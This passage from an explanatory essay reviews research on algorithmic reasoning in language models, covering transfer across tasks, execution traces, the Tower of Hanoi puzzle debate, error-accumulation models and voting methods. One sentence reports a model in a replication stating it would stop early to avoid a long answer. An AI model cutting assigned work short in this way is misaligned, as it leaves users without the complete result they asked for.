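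Ibarz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which joint training helped more clearly. A network learned breadth-first search and the Bellman–Ford algorithm better together than separately. But the two algorithms are closely related, since Bellman–Ford finds shortest paths when links have different lengths, and breadth-first search can be seen as the special case in which all the lengths are equal.

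Problems four times the training size are a fairly mild test of extrapolation. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) introduced a harder benchmark. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) reports that this benchmark goes up to 100 times the training size, and that networks still struggled outside their training range despite large improvements. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) criticised the original benchmark for unrepresentative data and uninformative validation scores.

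### Borrowing length from a related task

Ziyang Cai and colleagues tested for transfer more directly in *Extrapolation by Association*. They trained small transformers from scratch on short examples of a main task together with longer examples of one or two helper tasks. They then tested the models on main-task examples as long as the helper examples.

| Main task | Trained up to | Helper tasks | Trained up to |
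|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | 16 digits | Column sums without carries, and marking the carries | 32 digits |
| Reverse addition | 16 digits | Reverse subtraction | 32 digits |
| Reverse addition | 8 digits | Multiplication with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding the character that follows a given piece of the string | 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching its letter case | 16 characters | Each of the two operations separately | 32 characters |
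| Tracing a depth-first search of a maze | 32 points | Finding the shortest path | 64 points |

Transformers that trained only on the main task failed on inputs longer than those in their training. When they also trained on the helper tasks, they often succeeded on the main task up to the helpers' training length. This also worked for the maze tasks when the main and helper tasks switched roles.

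The relation between the tasks made the difference, not the longer texts alone. The researchers tested this by pairing addition with a task in the same format that only required copying the first number, and by pairing copying a string with reversing one. Neither pairing extended the main task to longer inputs. Practice at reversing did help when the main task was reversing and switching case.

Some of the paired tasks were very closely related. In 478 + 256, the column sums without carrying give 624, and the carries add the remaining 110. A network that has practised both helper tasks on 32-digit numbers has learned nearly all of 32-digit addition except how to combine the two parts. Removing either helper weakened the transfer, and the column sums helped more than the carries.

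The transfer also had limits. Accuracy stayed low on sums longer than 32 digits, which neither the main task nor the helpers had included. Transfer worked best when the helper's training length was between half and twice that of the main task. Results differed considerably between runs that used the same data but different starting weights. The network seems to have learned that what works for 32 digits in one task works in the other, but not that a procedure applies at any length.

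The researchers then examined whether the tasks used the same attention heads. They replaced the output of each of the network's 36 heads with an average value, one head at a time, and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task. In most related pairs, the two tasks depended on more similar heads at the points in training when transfer was stronger. An unrelated pair didn't show this pattern. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether preventing the tasks from sharing heads would stop the transfer.

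They also fine-tuned versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, saved at different points in its training on ordinary text and code, on reverse addition and mazes. The longer a version had trained on text and code, the further it extrapolated. The model could hardly do reverse addition at first, and the maze problems used symbols it had never seen, so it hadn't simply practised these tasks before. This is transfer between much less similar tasks, but it goes from general text to algorithms, and proponents also need evidence of transfer from algorithms to other reasoning.

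### Running programs and writing them

Real programs offer far more variety than 30 textbook algorithms. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) ran about 300,000 Python functions and recorded execution traces, which show the values of variables as a program runs. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the traces. On CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict the output of short programs, models fine-tuned to give the output directly scored 49.3%, while the best trace format reached 79.7%. On a binary counter, one version made 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

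The researchers next asked whether this skill helped with anything else. They fine-tuned the base model on a mixture of coding examples, with and without traces, for the same number of steps. The comparison therefore controls for the amount of training. These are the results for their best trace format, at 10% of the mixture:

| Test | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | 56.7% | 58.5% |
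| Writing programs (MBPP) | 52.2% | 53.0% |
| School mathematics in words (GSM8K) | 66.3% | 67.5% |

The HumanEval gain is about three of the test's 164 problems. Another trace format lowered the HumanEval score to 53.7% and the GSM8K score to 65.0%. Differences this small and inconsistent could easily be due to chance. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues conclude that traces did little to improve coding.

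Another of their results suggests that the skill can be very narrow. Fine-tuning models to predict outputs directly raised scores on that task from 36.4% to 41.8%, but slightly lowered scores on the reverse task, finding an input that produces a given output. Fine-tuning them to find inputs had the opposite effect. A person who understood a program better would probably improve at both tasks.

Meta trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, on a much larger collection that included traces of more than 120 million functions. *CWM* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of the traces. Researchers trained four 8-billion-parameter models on the same total amount of data and changed only the mixture in the last stage. The mixture's ingredients included data from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to existing software, and data from an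 automated agent working on software faults.

| Special data in the last stage | Predicting outputs | Finding inputs | Fixing real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29.3 percentage points but did not change software repair. Agent sessions, which are practice at fixing software, raised repair by 3.7 points. Traces also helped somewhat with finding inputs, which they did not do in the smaller study. The studies used different amounts of trace data, which may explain this, but their models and training methods also differed.

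The finished Code World Model fixed 53.9% of the problems in the repair test, SWE-bench Verified, on a single attempt. This experiment provides no evidence that the traces contributed to that score. However, the four smaller models did not receive the reinforcement learning that the finished model did, and traces might be more useful as preparation for that stage.

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) examined what the finished model had learned about execution itself. The model had to apply simple functions in turn, each to the result of the one before. With five functions, it solved all ten problems for each of seven kinds of data, including numbers, lists and sets. On text strings, it solved 75% of problems with two functions and 25% with five, although it got individual functions right about 95% of the time. If errors at each step were independent, it would have solved about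 79% of the five-function problems.

Rahmani suspects that the model's trouble with strings comes from how it divides text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters are split into different tokens, so the model can't find the separator by looking for its token. If this is right, the model learned a fairly general way to combine steps, but tokenization prevented it from using that method on strings. The practice transferred across many kinds of data but produced almost no gain in fixing software, at least in Meta's smaller models.

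According to Rahmani, other recent studies also found mixed benefits from traces, and in one of them, traces of functions written by people made performance worse.

### From code to mathematics and logic

The format of the practice may decide whether it helps outside code. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, started from one collection of programs and turned it into several kinds of training data. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on each kind and gave it seven tests, most of them outside programming. The table shows two mathematics tests, a collection of logic and language puzzles called BBH, and the average of all seven:

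| Training | LiveBench mathematics | MATH500 | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 56.7 |
| Writing programs | 33.1 | 82.4 | 69.7 | 47.2 |
| Raw execution traces | 3.1 | 84.8 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
| CodeI/O | 62.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 56.9 |
| Traces rewritten as prose | 61.0 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 58.5 |

Training on raw traces lowered scores sharply on one mathematics test, LiveBench, but barely on the other. If the model had lost its mathematical ability, both scores should have fallen sharply, so much of the drop on LiveBench probably comes from answers in the wrong form. Jung and colleagues also attribute the drop to the mismatch between traces and ordinary written reasoning.

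To avoid this mismatch, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite each trace as a person might explain it. CodeI/O (Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses prose explanations, but the larger model that writes them doesn't see the trace and is only told afterward whether its answer was right. In this comparison, Qwen3-32B wrote the explanations for both methods.

Nearly half of the 1.8-point average gain from rewritten traces came from BBH, where CodeI/O did just as well. Both sets of explanations came from a larger model, so the smaller one may have learned to imitate its style of reasoning, which would help with puzzles whether or not the examples involved code. The 1.6-point difference between the two methods is better evidence that accurate traces matter. A fairer test of transfer from execution would also train a model on the same number of Qwen3-32B explanations of problems that don't involve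 code.

*Absolute Zero*, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, removes the larger model. A language model invents small Python problems, solves them, and learns by reinforcement, with an interpreter checking its answers. In each problem, the model has to find a program's output, its input, or a program that fits given examples. Versions with 7 billion parameters improved by more than ten percentage points on average on mathematics tests, although this stage of training used no outside mathematics problems.

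This is the best evidence here that practice with programs can improve reasoning in another subject. It doesn't isolate the effect of executing programs, because the practice also included writing them from examples. The models had also already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so the practice may have helped them use it more reliably.

### New skills or better use of old ones

Yue and colleagues tested that possibility for reinforcement learning in general in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They varied the number of attempts models got at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the trained models did better than their base models. With many attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Training had made good solutions more frequent but had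 not extended the range of problems the models could solve.

Making good solutions more frequent is still an improvement, because a model that finds the right method once in 200 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right. But on this account, practice at algorithms could improve a model's mathematics only where the base model already had the necessary skill.

In 2025, Yuan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using a more controlled task. They first taught a model individual string functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of them. The model learned to handle longer combinations than it had practised, and the skill carried over to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic operations. Ordinary supervised training on the same data didn't have this effect. The result suggests that combining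 steps is a skill that can transfer to other tasks, provided the model has already learned their steps.

*OMEGA*, a 2025 mathematics benchmark by Sun and colleagues, has separate tests for harder problems of a familiar kind, problems that combine skills the model learned individually, and problems that can be solved well only with an unfamiliar strategy. After reinforcement learning, Qwen models improved considerably on the harder problems, only a little on combining skills, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new strategy.

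The results on combining skills may conflict because joining two string functions is simpler than joining two kinds of mathematical argument. In OMEGA, models improved on harder versions of the problems they were trained on but showed little improvement in other kinds of generalization, which is what sceptics would predict for algorithm execution.

### Brackets before books

It is hard to measure what practice at algorithms adds to a model already trained on much of the internet. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) instead trained new language models first on sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as balanced brackets, and then on ordinary data. The later training was more efficient even when procedural sequences made up only 0.1% of the data. Models given this initial training reached the same prediction error on web text as models without it, using only 55% as much of the text. The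 savings for code and mathematics were smaller.

Here, abstract practice also helps with ordinary language, which none of the trace experiments showed. But a model can lower its prediction error by learning grammar and common facts sooner, without reasoning any better. Balanced brackets mainly require a model to keep track of what came earlier and find it again, which is useful in almost any text. The result is therefore evidence that a basic skill shared by many tasks transfers, and weaker evidence on whether a model that has learned to sort lists will reason better about anything else.

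### An experiment that could settle the question

Meta's comparison kept the amount of training equal, and Cai and colleagues included unrelated tasks as a control, but neither tested reasoning outside code and algorithms. A decisive experiment would combine these features. It could start with three copies of one language model and give each the same amount of further training:

- One copy practises executing algorithms from several families, such as sorting, searching and string matching.
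- Another gets the same problems with the answers shuffled, so it sees the same format and lengths but can't learn the procedures.
- The last copy reads more ordinary text.

All three copies would then learn algorithms from a family that none of them had practised, such as geometry, and the researchers would count how many examples each copy needed. This would measure how efficiently each copy acquires new skills, which is what Chollet calls intelligence. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) provides a generator that writes out problems and their steps as text for thirty algorithms. The researchers would have to check that the families differ in their steps as well as their names. Otherwise, practice at breadth-first search might help with Bellman–Ford only because the two are nearly the same procedure.

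The copies would also need tests without code or mathematics, such as deciding whether several witness statements can all be true or planning a week of shifts from rules in plain English. Each kind of training would need several runs because Cai and colleagues' results varied so much with the starting weights.

If the copy that practised algorithms learned geometry faster than the other two, it would have gained something that applies to algorithms in general. If it also did better on the witness statements, the sceptics' claim that the skill is specific to the benchmark would be very hard to defend. If the copy with shuffled answers improved just as much, the benefit would have come from the format.

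## Why language models fail on long executions

Learning a procedure and carrying it out a thousand times without a mistake are different abilities. When a language model fails a long puzzle, some researchers conclude that it can't reason through problems of that size. Others suspect that it had learned the procedure but made one mistake in carrying it out. Exact-match scoring gives both failures a zero, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

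Much of the dispute concerns a paper on reasoning models that Apple researchers published in June 2025 and that prompted Chan's argument about heuristics. The results below come from a later, revised version.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Apple's researchers wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks.
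- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving one top block at a time.

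The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers compared the last two with similar models that answer without thinking first. They collected 25 attempts per model at each size. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt counted as a failure if it contained a single illegal move.

The ordinary models did better than the reasoning models on small puzzles but worse on medium ones. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). It collapsed at four checkers a side in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and at three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

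Two other findings seemed to point to a problem beyond occasional slips. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter, even though most of the token allowance was unused. When the researchers put a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Following an algorithm should take much less work than finding one, so the researchers concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps, and suggested that current methods may be approaching a fundamental barrier.

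The result with the supplied algorithm is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that already knows how to solve Tower of Hanoi gains nothing from being given the method again, so both explanations predict no improvement. Apple's researchers added Checker Jumping partly to answer this objection, since models are probably less familiar with it. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model following it would still have to find the solution by trial and error.

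### Objections, and a correction to one of them

Gary Marcus wrote about the results in the Guardian that month, under a headline about AI systems that break down over puzzles a child can do. But the models solved the versions a child might attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. Marcus's demand that AGI should do long arithmetic reliably is harder to dismiss, but it applies whatever causes the failures.

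The best-known opposing reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. It makes several objections, not all of which succeed.

Lawsen disputes the claim that accuracy collapses at around eight disks, arguing that the models run out of room or decline to write everything out. A move takes about 10 tokens, so n disks need about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model has room for at most 12 disks. This is a good objection to tests with 13 or more disks, which Apple's researchers have dropped, but eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens for the moves.

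An earlier version of the comment had a calculation that fitted the results much better. It assumed that a model writes out the complete list of moves again at every step, so the tokens needed grow with the square of the number of moves and the model runs out at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse begins. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix. He also corrected the stated number of tokens per move from 5 to 10.

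The corrected comment therefore relies on the models deliberately stopping early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model's output stated that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This probably explains some failures, and perhaps the shorter chains of thought, but it doesn't explain illegal moves early in the solution. Apple's researchers report that the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

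Lawsen is right about River Crossing. The original experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. These puzzles have no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. The revised paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and the researchers reply that the models already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, but he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Apple's researchers answer that running a program would not show whether a model can follow the steps itself. They are right, but a correct program is still evidence that the model has the procedure available. It is weak evidence of reasoning, because the recursive program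 is a standard textbook example that a model could recall in full.

He also objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. Each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while the original prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, which is hard to find even when some solution is easy to find. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### Replications that satisfied neither side

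*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position that the last one had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the puzzle did worse, having trouble from four disks upwards. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

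River Crossing gave the opposite result. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It also did well with a two-person boat. Apple's researchers had used that size for three pairs, where the accuracy of the models they tested collapsed. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that these puzzles have very few valid solutions, whereas a larger boat allows many. They tested only one model, with ten trials for each setting, but the results still show that puzzles with longer solutions aren't always harder.

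Language models can fail even when they don't have to keep track of where the disks are. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Their accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. At eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated a continuation it had already tried about 40% of the time.

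Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is largely the repetition of high-probability patterns. This conclusion goes well beyond their data, since they ran each test once and appear to have used the program only with models that don't think before answering. But the loops are evidence against the defence that the models know the procedure and only slip occasionally, because such a model should usually make progress between slips rather than return to the same position and repeat the same moves.

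*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates fresh problems for 44 kinds of task and leaves out any whose solution would be too long for the model. A model limited to 32,000 output tokens gets Tower of Hanoi problems with at most eight disks. Accuracy still fell sharply as problems became more complex, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group. Output limits are therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline. However, the scores don't isolate execution, because the hardest group includes Sudoku and graph colouring, where a solver may have to search.

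### Sixty-nine steps at 99%

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length it completes half the time, we set pⁿ = 0.5 and get

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the length grows by a factor of ten. (The same arithmetic matters for time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete.) For Tower of Hanoi, it predicts these chances of a perfect solution:

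| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the probability of success. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, accuracy plotted against the number of disks appears to collapse between six and nine disks, although the model is no worse at the last move than at the first. Apple's accuracy curve for this puzzle is therefore poor evidence that reasoning breaks down at a particular size.

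River Crossing is harder to explain this way. A model that fails 95% of the time over 11 moves would have to make errors on about 24% of its moves. Errors that frequent suggest that the model hasn't mastered the procedure. Each crossing requires checking who is with whom on both banks and in the boat, and the model may not have learned how to choose a good crossing. Apple's researchers suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit Dziri and colleagues' view that models piece together familiar calculations.

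Another of Apple's observations is hard to explain with a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. Two single runs could easily differ that much by chance. At 99% accuracy per move, a run has a 39% chance of making an error in the first 50 moves and a 37% chance of getting past 100. But averages over 25 attempts should be much closer together.

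Language models normally pick each token partly at random. Apple's researchers also tested whether this causes the errors by turning it off for DeepSeek-R1. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the model's success rate fell from 18.2% to zero. But each number of disks has only one starting position, so without randomness the model should give almost the same answer every time. The test is therefore little better than one attempt at each size, and one failure is unsurprising when the success rate is 18%. The model could also make errors in its calculation that have nothing to do with picking tokens at random.

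### Mistakes that invite more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "river" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the totals after the turns river, chair, river should be 40, 25 and 65.

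The experimenters first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had to answer without writing out their working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Constant accuracy would explain this only if it were about 95.5% or lower per turn, which is below the model's first-turn accuracy. The measured accuracy of individual turns did fall as the conversation went on.

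Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were making mistakes partly because of their own earlier mistakes. After a series of wrong totals, the most likely continuation of the text may be another wrong total. To test this, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Its accuracy fell as that share rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too became less accurate when it had some.

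This is good evidence that errors aren't independent, but self-conditioning can't explain the first error in a run, because until then the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate. On tests where one wrong move fails the whole attempt, only the first error affects the score, so the accuracy a model loses simply because the text has become long is more relevant. Self-conditioning matters more when a model can still recover from an error, as in the experiment by Su and colleagues, where the models could see all their previous moves and kept looping.

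Qwen3 models that thought before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task rather than merely continue the text, and the model's earlier thinking is no longer in its context at the next turn. They also found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier totals while thinking.

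The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, these figures would imply a step accuracy of about 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would produce an 18-fold difference in length.

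A model can add a list of numbers in any order or in groups, so 2,176 additions don't require 2,176 consecutive steps, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. By contrast, a model that solves Tower of Hanoi by working from one position to the next needs every earlier move to be right.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the assumption of independent errors fits real results badly. In their account, the model's attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens at each step, as well as to the few that matter. When a long input contains only a few different symbols, the resulting small errors tend to push in the same direction, so they add up. The model writes a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold.

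If c is the length of the task, the predicted accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. The number r measures the noise for each token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. When q = 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

For illustration, the table sets r at 0.0001 and compares this formula with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100:

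| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 300 | 11% | 25% |

Accumulated noise leaves short tasks almost untouched and then ruins longer ones quickly, again without any sudden change inside the model.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to write the first c moves for ten disks. The disks had scrambled labels, so a memorised solution would be useless, and the prompt gave a rule for finding the disk to move at each turn. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell with length, much as Apple's researchers had found, and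 the formula fitted the decline.

They take the fit as evidence that accumulated errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, cause the decline. The fit alone isn't strong evidence for this, because they chose r and q separately for each model and task, and many other processes would produce a flat stretch followed by a decline. The fit was about as good when they assumed that the errors partly cancel, though the values of q were then harder to interpret.

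Their more persuasive evidence comes from changing the prompt. For multiplication, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 478 becomes 4x² + 7x + 8 and each digit carries a label for its place. Flash then became more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt. The labels work much like the index hints that helped small transformers add, and they should help if the model has trouble finding the right digits.

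The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When the prompt forced it to follow one method, the formula fitted again. If they are right, some long failures happen because the model chooses procedures inconsistently, which is closer to what Apple's researchers describe than to a slip.

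### Where voting works and where it fails

Doing each step several times and taking the most common answer can correct random slips. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the limits of this method. They gave models a strategy for choosing each move in Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Their Checker Jumping strategy identifies a good move directly, without the trial and error in Apple's version. Every move was a separate request that contained only the current position, so the model had no long text to lose track of and no earlier mistakes to imitate.

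In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. At an 8% error rate, 255 consecutive moves would almost never succeed without voting. This may be why Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' stepwise requests didn't help, since splitting a task shortens the answers but doesn't check them.

Suppose instead that the model answers repeatedly until one answer is ahead of the others by k votes. If its attempts are independent, it has an error rate e and every error gives the same wrong answer, then the wrong answer wins with a probability of about

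(e / (1 − e))ᵏ.

If each vote has an 8% error rate and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the error rate per move after voting is about one in 1,500. With a lead of seven, it is about one in 27 million. Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and a system with the lower error rate would complete all of them correctly about 96% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues used a method of this kind in 2025 to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi task without an error. As Pushkin and Abbé describe it, their system gives each step to a separate model call, takes votes, and throws out suspicious-looking answers. This is strong evidence that a run doesn't have to fail just because it is long. But the experimenters decided how to divide the task, and their software carried the position from one call to the next, so the model didn't have to keep its place through the million steps.

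Checker Jumping shows what voting can't fix. Most moves were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few of them wrong more than half the time. If a model gives the right answer with a probability of 40% and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a majority of nine votes is right only 27% of the time. More votes would make it worse. These are the percentages of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved:

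| Checkers a side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, the model solved nearly every puzzle that had 14 or 16 checkers on each side, but few or none that had 13, 15 or 17. Random errors that accumulate with length could not produce this pattern.

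In most of its errors, o4-mini chose the right move but wrote down the new position wrongly, typically leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. GPT-5.2 tended to add one. This looks like the same weakness that Zhou and colleagues had found in small transformers, which have trouble copying strings with repeated symbols. Tower of Hanoi has no rows of identical pieces because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they haven't tested it.

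The paper's own method, LEAD, gets past most of the hard moves by looking ahead. If the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made, then takes votes on the rest. This works because a model can be more likely to get a hard move right when it starts predicting from an earlier position. With 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

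So the model could make the move it kept getting wrong, but getting it to do so took many tokens. With 17 checkers a side, LEAD used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, or roughly 135,000 per move.

### Telling a slip from a missing procedure

Some errors, like the lost checker, fit neither missing reasoning nor accumulated slips, because they recur at the same place but involve no failure to plan. Repeating a run many times would help separate these cases, since random slips should occur at different moves while a systematic error should recur at the same one. Researchers could then ask the model for only the next move from each position where it failed. If it usually answers correctly, it can do the step, and something about the long execution causes the failure.

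Testing whether a model fails because it lacks a procedure requires an unfamiliar puzzle, since the model may remember how to solve Tower of Hanoi. Experimenters could invent the rules, give every piece its own label to prevent copying errors, and keep the number of moves fixed. Some runs would give the model a rule that determines each move, and the others would leave it to find one. If both groups made the same errors, execution would be the problem. If the rule helped a lot, the model could execute a procedure but not find it. Apple's comparison had this form, but one of its puzzles was too familiar, and for the other the model was given a search procedure instead of a rule that determines each move.

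The published puzzle results also don't cover the models of late 2026. The newest model in the Checker Jumping tests was GPT-5.2, which ran at a low reasoning setting. The closest evidence for the late-2026 models is Mohsenvand's addition test, in which the leading models failed only on some of the sums with 300 or 1,000 digits. If long addition is a fair guide, they are much better at long executions than the models in Apple's paper, but the comparison is indirect because Tower of Hanoi has a different structure.

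A model that makes errors only on the longest sums may be slipping occasionally, or it may be using a method that works up to a few hundred digits and then breaks. Researchers could easily learn more by giving the model the same failed 1,000-digit sum 20 times and having it write out its working. If most attempts were correct and the wrong digit moved around in the rest, the model would be slipping. An error in the same column every time would give researchers a particular step to investigate.

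## What the results imply for AGI timelines

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) seldom discuss sorting or long addition. Such experiments matter to them through a chain of premises, which *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* set out in June 2024:

1. To do the work of an AI researcher, or anything as demanding, an AI system needs general reasoning.
2. Language models may be incapable of it.
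3. Another hundredfold increase in scale may not change that.
4. Tools and scaffolding (software that calls a model repeatedly and manages its work) may not make up for it.
5. In that case, AGI needs at least one significant breakthrough, and nobody can date it by extending the trend of past models.

The post questioned Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, based on such trends, that AI could be doing an AI researcher's job by 2027. It remarked that an AI system could hardly stage a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators.

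Experiments on algorithms are mainly relevant to the second premise. A few are relevant to the third, such as Anil and colleagues' finding that a model 260 times larger extrapolated hardly any better. The experiments matter much less for the fourth, because executing a fixed procedure is the easiest ability to hand over to a tool. A model that can write a sorting program doesn't need to sort the list itself. Even a permanent weakness at long addition would be compatible with short timelines, as long as the model used a calculator when it needed one.

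The argument gives less support for early AGI. If models can reason generally, one obstacle to early AGI is gone, but a shortage of data or computing power could still delay it. The need for a breakthrough doesn't rule out early AGI either, since the breakthrough could come next year.

### Evidence that lasted four months

In mid-2024, the post's author was most convinced by language models' failures at rearranging blocks, scheduling trips and meetings, and solving Chollet's ARC puzzles, which most smart people find fairly easy. Researchers had also disguised the block problems by replacing their ordinary words, so that models couldn't rely on remembered examples. Even the largest models then solved almost none of them.

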